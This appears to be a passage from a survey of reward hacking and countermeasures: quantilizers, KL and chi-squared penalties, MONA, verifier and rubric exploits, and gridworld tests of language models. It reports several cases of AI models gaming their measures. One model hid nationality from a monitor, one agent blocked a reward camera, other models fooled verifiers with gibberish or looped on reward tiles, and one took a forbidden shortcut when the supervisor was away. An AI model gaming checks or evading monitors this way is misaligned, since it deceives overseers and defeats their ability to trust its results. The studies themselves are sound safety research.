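A quantilizer sets a firmer limit. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to the reference probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes the kind of agent she wanted to avoid, one that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

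With *q* = 1 per cent, the exploit has a probability of 0.001 out of the remaining 0.01, so the quantilizer picks it 10 per cent of the time. The table compares this with the KL penalty and adds a case in which the exploit scores 20.

| Policy | Chance of the exploit if it scores 10 | Chance of the exploit if it scores 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 0.6% | 4.3% |
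| KL penalty, β = 2 | 8.3% | 93% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 89% | more than 99.99% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | 10% |

The quantilizer's figure stays the same because it uses the scores only to rank outputs. It can make no output more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference policy, here 100 times. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the reference policy's, even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 random samples has much the same effect, and selects the exploit 9.5 per cent of the time.

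How much safety a bound of this kind provides depends on the reference policy. If people acting normally cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 1 per cent might cause one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. These factors multiply when an agent quantilizes successive actions separately, so two such actions can make a harmful pair 10,000 times as likely. Ranking complete plans instead keeps the factor at 100.

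A quantilizer is unlikely to find strategies that its reference policy rarely follows. With *q* = 0.01, a strategy that the reference policy would follow once in a billion attempts will turn up at most once in ten million, however good it is. Lowering *q* makes good, rare strategies more likely to turn up, but it weakens the bound on expected harm by the same factor.

### When the errors have heavy tails

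The worked example assumed a single exploit with a known score. In practice a proxy may have many flaws, and a few of them may produce enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how this affects the KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. The paper models the proxy score U as the sum of the true value V and an error X, and examines how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

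A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This policy behaves normally almost all the time, but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score.

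To see how, suppose that a policy produces outputs scoring above *t* with probability 10/*t*, which contributes at least 10 to its average score. The KL divergence depends on how rare such outputs were to begin with:

| Target score, *t* | Share of outputs above *t* | KL divergence if the original chance was 1/*t*² | KL divergence if the original chance was e^(−*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
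| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can achieve the same gain in score while staying very close to the reference policy, by aiming for rarer and larger scores. If the true value has a light tail, meaning extreme values are exponentially rare, a policy this close to the reference policy can't be much better than it, so the huge scores must be almost entirely error.

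The penalty does work when V and X are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit. Reducing β then raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues show why independence matters with a case in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but makes errors only on middling outputs. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the average true value falls back to where it started.

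They also tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked light-tailed, while one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found some, but they were so improbable that using one of them 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

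Kwa and colleagues claim only that the penalty doesn't exclude the disastrous policies, not that training will find them. They suspect that dependence between error and quality explains overoptimisation, the decline in real quality that earlier experiments found when training on a proxy went on too long. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

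Heavy-tailed errors are less dangerous with a quantilizer, because its bound does not depend on the size of the scores, but they can still make it useless. When errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, an agent that picks at random from outputs above a very high threshold does no better on average than the reference policy.

### Staying in familiar states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that Skalse and colleagues' definition sets too high a standard for a proxy. Designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they can picture. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for commuting time as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward whose correlation, *r*, with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere,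 the two rewards may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy did.

In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while drivers stuck behind these cars waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block slip roads, so this falls outside the range of behaviour for which average speed was a good proxy.

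Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, it is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (new frequency ÷ old frequency − 1) over the states and actions that the new policy visits. If the correlation *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², and a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

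This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it compares the states the policies visit, whereas the usual penalty compares their choices of action in each state, and small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Second, the chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. If an output becomes 890 times as likely, as the exploit did at β = 1, it contributes log 890, or 6.8, to the average that makes up the KL divergence, but 889 to the average for χ².

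The results below are median true rewards over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat model | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
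| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

With no penalty, the agents did far worse than the reference policy in all five environments. The chi-squared penalty prevented this everywhere, and agents trained with it achieved most of the possible gain in traffic and glucose control. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns, the penalised agent gained only about 1.1 points of a possible 9.6. For the chat model, which answers once and stops, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising states, so only the change from KL to chi-squared made a difference. The "true" reward for the chat model was itself a larger reward model.

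These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty strengths. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that a designer who lacks the true reward can't do this. They also found that the original method undertrained the neural network that estimates how unfamiliar a state is, so agents still reached states that the reference policy never visited.

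### Pessimistic scoring

Liu, Sun and Zheng train the agent on whichever reward would score its current policy lowest, out of all those that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with comparable true reward. The cautious agent in inverse reward design used the same principle when it judged a plan by the least favourable interpretation of the reward.

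The agent may become too cautious, because nothing limits how bad a state might be if the reference policy never visits it. Liu, Sun and Zheng reduce the problem by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. This assumption rules out many far-fetched rewards, but agents trained this way lost some of their advantage when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the list.

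A simpler kind of pessimism uses an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 4, 5 and 6, and an exploit 12, 9 and 0. The exploit has the higher average, 7 against 5, but the lower minimum, 0 against 4. An agent trained on the minimum would choose the ordinary answer. Designers can also subtract a multiple of the spread in the models' scores from the average.

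Taking the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models works when the models' errors differ. If all the raters overrate long answers, every model will probably overrate them too, and the minimum will be too high. Ensembles also need more computing, and they penalise a new and excellent answer if the models score it differently. When Liu, Sun and Zheng tried an ensemble on a chat model, the ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward and had a lower worst-case score than their own method.

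*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a related method, with up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method reduces an action's influence when several networks disagree about its long-term value or when human raters disagree about its reward. However, the raters were simulated, and the method assumes that a measure's errors are largest where disagreement is greatest, which does not hold for a bias that everyone shares.

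### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also penalise changes to the world that the task doesn't require. This is a practical version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's suggestion that the robot should keep everything missing from its objective unchanged. It is hard to say what counts as a change without listing everything that matters.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2020. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. The agent never has to pursue them, but it loses points if an action changes how well it could, compared with doing nothing. An action that destroys or permanently blocks something usually affects many of these goals at once.

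In the grid where a box stands between the agent and its goal, suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 and each requiring the box to be in a different cell. If pushing the box into a corner makes three of them impossible, the average loss is 0.75. If the careful route takes two extra steps and the agent loses 1 point for each, it chooses that route when the weight on the penalty exceeds 2/0.75, or about 2.7. The designer doesn't have to mention boxes or corners in the penalty, but does have to choose auxiliary goals that they affect.

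With a penalty weight of 100, an action that changes the agent's abilities by an average of only 0.1 incurs a penalty of 10 points, and the agent may do nothing, whereas with a weight of 1 it pushes the box into the corner. Some tasks consist of making large changes, which a penalty on change will also discourage. Many hacks have no lasting side effects. For example, a penalty on irreversible change would hardly affect the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt, because it can suck the dirt up again.

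### Rewarding one step at a time

The dumping vacuum cleaner has to give up something now for a later reward, since Dump earns nothing until the next Suck. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) to remove the incentive for such strategies. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be.

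With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary training credits Dump with 0.9 points because the Suck that follows will earn 1 point. Under MONA, Dump earns its immediate reward of 0 plus the owner's approval for emptying the bag on the carpet, which is presumably also 0. Moving towards a dirty square has no immediate reward either, but the owner can see why it is useful and approve it. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step makes sense to the owner.

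Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that first writes test cases for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the first step depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on the held-back tests.

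MONA also avoided reward hacking in two other experiments. In one, a language model rewrites loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decides on them. Ordinary training taught it to encode the nationality in a way that a monitor missed. In the other, an agent in a grid world is meant to score with only one block, but it can obstruct the camera that its reward depends on and then score a second time. The overseer doesn't have to detect a hack for MONA to work, because training never rewards the first step for what the second step achieves.

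In MONA, the overseer must base approval on a prediction of what an action will lead to, rather than on what happened. When approval depended on outcomes, multi-step hacks could return. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user, and the agent still has an incentive to make its action sound useful to the overseer. MONA removes only incentives that training creates, so a model that had acquired a habit of gaming its measure elsewhere might keep it.

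MONA reduces performance by ruling out good plans that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to leading players, who recognised only after the game how good it was. An overseer would not have approved it. Go has a reliable measure of success, so a program can safely learn moves that baffle observers. Where the measure is doubtful, a baffling plan may be a discovery or a hack, and MONA gives up the discoveries to avoid the hacks. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify that sacrifice, and recommended the method only as preparation for much more capable systems.

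## Does learning a measure close the gap with what people want?

A learned measure can agree with every human judgement in its training data and still reward the wrong behaviour once an agent optimises it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has no Dump action, and its owner watches three eight-step runs in which it cleans both squares, one square or neither. The owner prefers them in that order. The table compares three measures that a reward model might learn from these preferences. Weighted suction, which we invented for the example, gives 8 points for sucking up dirt while the other square is dirty and 6 points while the other is clean.

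| What the machine does | Dirt sucked up | Clean squares | Weighted suction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Cleans one square | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Cleans neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dumps and sucks in square A (needs a Dump action) | 4 | 4 | 32 |

All three measures rank the owner's three runs correctly, so a reward model that learned any of them would make no errors on the data. If the machine later gains a Dump action, an agent that maximises clean squares will still clean the floor, but one that maximises either of the other measures will score higher by dumping dirt and collecting it again.

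More opinions about the same runs would not fix this. How often people disagree can show how much better one run is than another, which might rule out the plain dirt count. But weighted suction and clean squares give these runs exactly the same totals, so no amount of data about these runs could distinguish the two measures.

Comparing clips of an idle machine on a clean floor and on a dirty one would rule out both suction measures. But a reward model that counted clean squares and added 3 points for every Dump would also fit that comparison, because no clip contains a Dump. Under that model, the dumper in the table would score 16 and the cleaner 14.

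### Low error and high regret

Low training error can occur together with high regret, which is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible result. Fluri and colleagues studied this general problem in a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. A short calculation shows how it can happen and what a low error does guarantee.

Let ε be the average size of the learned measure's errors over the data. Suppose that neither the trained policy nor the best policy produces any behaviour more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The measure's average error on each policy is then at most Cε. If training finds the policy with the highest learned score, that policy can be worse than the best one only to the extent that the measure overrates it or underrates the best one. Therefore

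regret ≤ 2Cε

If every possible behaviour makes up at least a share *p* of the data, C can't exceed 1/*p*. A designer who keeps the same mix of data and makes the error small enough can therefore guarantee as little regret as they like.

However, the average error may have to be very small to guarantee low regret. Suppose that one clip in 1,000 shows the machine dumping dirt, and that the reward model overrates those clips by 10 points but scores all the others perfectly. Its average error is 0.01, but for a policy that always dumps, the error is 10. To guarantee a regret below 1, the designer would need an average error below 0.0005. Language models can write so many different replies that most have almost no chance of appearing in the data, so the guarantee has little practical value for them.

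*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the fitted reward converges to it as the number of comparisons grows, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the fitted reward succeeds if the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

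### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured how quickly a real reward model goes wrong, which these results don't show. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had improved.

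They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

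Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Their values differ between methods. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero when d = 10. Reaching d = 5 would take almost 200 billion samples per question, but the experiment stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

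Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the data, so the proxy learns to favour length and keeps rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, half of every gain on the proxy is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never declines.

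Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

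*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimisation in methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the real score. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

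Aouad and colleagues added a rule for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe as neatly. In their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Even somebody who could identify the best of them would gain no more than the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve, which grows very slowly. The theoretical ceiling is about 3.8 standard deviations above average for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

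Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew with √log M and clearly did not grow in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, they could not tell whether it grew with √log M or log M. They also used the gold model to find when to stop optimising, which a designer without one can't do.

As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, all these gold-model experiments leave out any mismatch between people's labels and what people want, which is a separate error from a proxy's failure to match the labels.

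### Judgements that mix means with ends

People judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next, which can make their labels misleading. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of choosing between two cars partly by how well each will age. Someone watching a robot look for treasure will likewise prefer a clip in which it moves towards the treasure, even if it never arrives. The usual method attributes every preference to rewards within the clip, so the reward model may learn to reward moving towards the treasure for its own sake.

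Van Roy shows how much damage this can do with the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, in which an agent settles in an intermediate state and never goes to the goal. Suppose the goal earns M = 100 points, the intermediate state actually loses the agent 1 point, and a full round takes 100 steps, with the other steps earning nothing. The table shows the average reward per step if the learned measure gives the intermediate state M/20 = 5 points.

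| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round to the goal | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

Staying in the intermediate state is the worst that the agent can do under the true reward. The lecture defines the degree of mixing, β, by writing the learned reward as

(1 − β) × true reward + β × long-run value

apart from a change of scale or a constant. Long-run value means the future reward that a person expects from a state. Van Roy states a theorem that, for any fixed β above zero, the agent ends up with the worst possible result if M is large enough and visits to the goal are rare enough. The theorem concerns this one environment, so it shows that a slight error can be disastrous without showing how often it will be.

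Van Roy also describes a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and people preferred clips that showed progress towards the key. An agent trained on their choices stopped at the top of the ladder.

His proposed remedy changes how the model explains a choice. It scores a clip by the rewards inside it plus V, the long-run value of the state in which it ends:

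P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) + V(end of A) − r(B) − V(end of B) )

The model learns both *r* and V from people's choices. It can then attribute a preference for climbing the ladder to a higher V at the top, without having to assign any reward to being there.

### Rules against learned verifiers

When problems have known solutions, researchers can compare written and learned measures directly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did so for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, testing three rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99 per cent of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but on average the rules recognised only 86 per cent of the correct answers. For instance, they could reject "180 minutes" when the listed solution was "3 hours". The share of correct answers recognised fell as the models writing the answers became stronger, and one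 verifier recognised only 47 per cent of correct answers in a set of general science questions.

A language model can recognise many of the correct answers that a rule rejects. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that applies the rule first and uses a language model to check only the answers that the rule rejects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different verifiers. The model trained with the rule alone averaged 55.0 per cent on a set of mathematics tests. The table shows the results of adding a learned verifier. The first two columns cover only answers that the rule had rejected, and the third shows how often a misleading opening phrase made the verifier accept a wrong answer.

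| Learned verifier | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Fooled by a misleading opening | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% | 49% | 21.7% | 57.3% on the tests, no hacking detected |
| The same model after training to verify answers | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | 55.6% on the tests, hacked after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | No hacking detected |

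Training made the general model better at judging ordinary answers but easier to exploit. The model being trained on mathematics learned to earn reward by outputting a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. Its measured reward jumped while its answers got worse according to GPT-4o, which served as an independent check.

This exploit could earn more reward than real attempts at hard problems. In a separate test, the trained verifier accepted meaningless symbols 29.5 per cent of the time, so a meaningless symbol might earn about 0.3 points on average. If a model can solve a hard problem only one time in ten, real attempts earn it at most 0.1. The rule's mistakes are much less dangerous, because rejecting a correct answer slows learning but doesn't reward nonsense.

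The results for xVerify show that training a verifier doesn't necessarily make it fragile. xVerify outputs a verdict directly, whereas the other two write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think that text in an answer can steer this reasoning. If so, letting a judge reason before it scores makes its decisions easier for people to inspect but also makes it easier to manipulate. They also warn against trusting the untrained verifier just because it wasn't exploited. Meaningless symbols fooled it almost a quarter of the time, and a stronger model might have found this weakness.

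### Keeping the rule in charge

In the hybrid verifier, an answer that fails the rule can still get full reward if the language model wrongly accepts it. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called HERO that limits how much reward an answer can gain this way.

The first experiment tested verifiers on 750 answers to problems chosen because their solutions were hard to check. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68 per cent of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while another accepted only 10 per cent of the correct answers. A learned reward model with a low threshold accepted 92 per cent of the correct answers but also 46 per cent of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold reduced both figures.

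HERO uses the rule to divide a group of answers into accepted and rejected, and uses the reward model only to rank answers within each part. Accepted answers receive rewards close to 1 and rejected ones receive rewards close to 0. With a permitted range of 0.1 on either side, four answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Rule's verdict | Reward model's score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | 6 | 1.1 |
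| B | Accepted | 2 | 0.9 |
| C | Rejected | 7 | 0.1 |
| D | Rejected | 3 | −0.1 |

The reward model scores answer C highest, but C still receives a much lower reward than B. If C is actually correct and the rule misclassified it, C still receives more than D. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, because these tend to be harder.

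On problems that are hard to verify, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 when trained on the rule alone, and 54.6 when trained on the reward model alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

HERO's protection is weakest when the rule rejects every answer in a group. With the rule alone, the agent would learn nothing from that question, so Tao and colleagues count the extra signal as an advantage. But the standard training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, so differences of 0.1 would affect training as strongly as far larger ones. The learned reward model alone would then determine what the agent learns from the questions it answers worst.

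### Two ways to game a rubric

Many tasks have no fixed rule for scoring answers, so designers write rubrics and have an AI judge check each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two problems that can arise. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

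To study the judge's mistakes, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the rewards in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

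With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many:

- **Partial credit:** The criterion asked for several things, and the judge accepted an answer that had only some of them (36 per cent of cases).
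- **Reading between the lines:** The judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated (35 per cent).
- **Loose matching:** The answer covered the right topic but not the specific claim (29 per cent).

An outside test confirmed that this was more than a disagreement between judges. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

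Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They had the model write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed while training was helping. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of when the panel's marks peaked.

Even with a better judge, the rubrics did not match the panel's overall preferences. When a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three models used the rubrics and preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

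The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent depended on avoiding faults such as false claims. If a rubric offers 9 points for including nine facts and 1 point for saying nothing false, an accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6, while a longer one with eight facts and two false claims scores 8. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or tedious.

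This is the most direct evidence here that judging individual points correctly is not enough. However, the panel consists of AI models, and the checks against human experts covered individual criteria, not overall preferences. The link between the rubrics' weights and the decline in quality is a correlation, and each configuration had only one run.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more controlled approach by planting known biases in the judge and observing how they lead to hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simple defence, which is to remove a random selection of criteria at each training step. All the answers to one question are scored with the same shortened rubric, but the selection keeps changing, so a fixed template is less likely to earn a high score every time. However, removing criteria can't add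 a penalty that the full rubric lacks.

### Attacking the measure before the agent does

Designers can also look for a reward model's errors themselves and train it not to repeat them. Leike and colleagues suggested this in 2018 but warned that people might have to review too many failures for it to be practical.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid that review. The researchers trained an attacking language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. The attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against leading reward models, which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers then paired each bad answer with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as better and retrained the target reward model. After two rounds,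 with about 1,000 new pairs in each, the attacks no longer worked. Designers could train a language model against the improved reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The same experiments cast doubt on penalising every disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. The correlation between two reward models' disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find gross failures but a poor way to tell which of two ordinary answers is better.

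Two later studies support the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained on hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting policy, and that an AI judge preferred their answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate auditor to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits in others. Attacks also carried over between tasks, since an attacker that learned to game coding tasks became more flattering.

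Bukharin and colleagues' method depends on the second reward model being right when the two models disagree. Like an ensemble, it can't expose a bias that both models share. Making the judge harder to fool would not have corrected the medical rubrics either, because they gave too little weight to false claims even when the judge applied them properly.

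## Do today's models still exploit measures that a program can check?

Current models do still exploit measures that a program can check. Published rates for 2026 run from under 1 per cent to almost 80 per cent, partly because models differ and partly because researchers count different things as cheating. When a program compares answers or runs tests, the check itself may have far fewer flaws than a learned judge, as supporters of fixed measures expect. But modern agents work inside a computer, where they can read files, edit code and run commands, and the test program may be one of the files.

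### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models in text versions of DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. One of the Qwen versions, called Thinking, reasons at length before it moves. Each model saw the grid as rows of symbols and had up to 50 steps. The prompt gave the available actions and the agent's identity but did not state the objective, and none of the models had trained on these grids.

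| Model | Boat race, observed reward | Boat race, hidden reward | Tomatoes, observed reward | Tomatoes, hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 7.78 | 3.78 |

In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini's observed reward was almost four times its hidden reward, which is consistent with it using the bucket to make dry plants look watered. It can't have stood in the bucket the whole time, though, because its observed reward would then have been close to the maximum of about 55.

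In the boat race, all four models scored higher on the hidden measure than on the observed one, so the gap between the scores doesn't reveal hacking, but their movements do. In one episode, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single arrow tile after step 36, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, by contrast, went round the track and came close to the highest possible hidden score.

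Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the other models did badly only because nobody had told them what to do. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what the Thinking version managed without being told. They conclude that the missing instruction is not the main problem. But Qwen3-235B-Instruct had also scored badly on observed reward, so it was probably confused rather than exploiting the measure. The 31-point gain suggests that not knowing the goal explained much of its failure.

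A model can also score well on the hidden measure by accident. In the grid with a tile that may halt the agent, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, which rewards an agent for not evading interruption. It had wrongly treated the tile as an object to collect and moved straight onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used group relative policy optimisation, the usual method for verifiable rewards, on four grids that included the boat race but not the tomato garden. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both observed and hidden reward. After training, the two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward in the boat race but about 0 of hidden reward. They did this by moving back and forth on one arrow, as DeepMind's agents had done.

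In the grid with a supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. We would expect this 15-point difference if the agent takes the forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor is away, because it then avoids a 30-point deduction in half the episodes.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the hacking to a failure to explore. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they never happened to complete a lap, and the training method can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding randomness, but none of these stopped the hacking.

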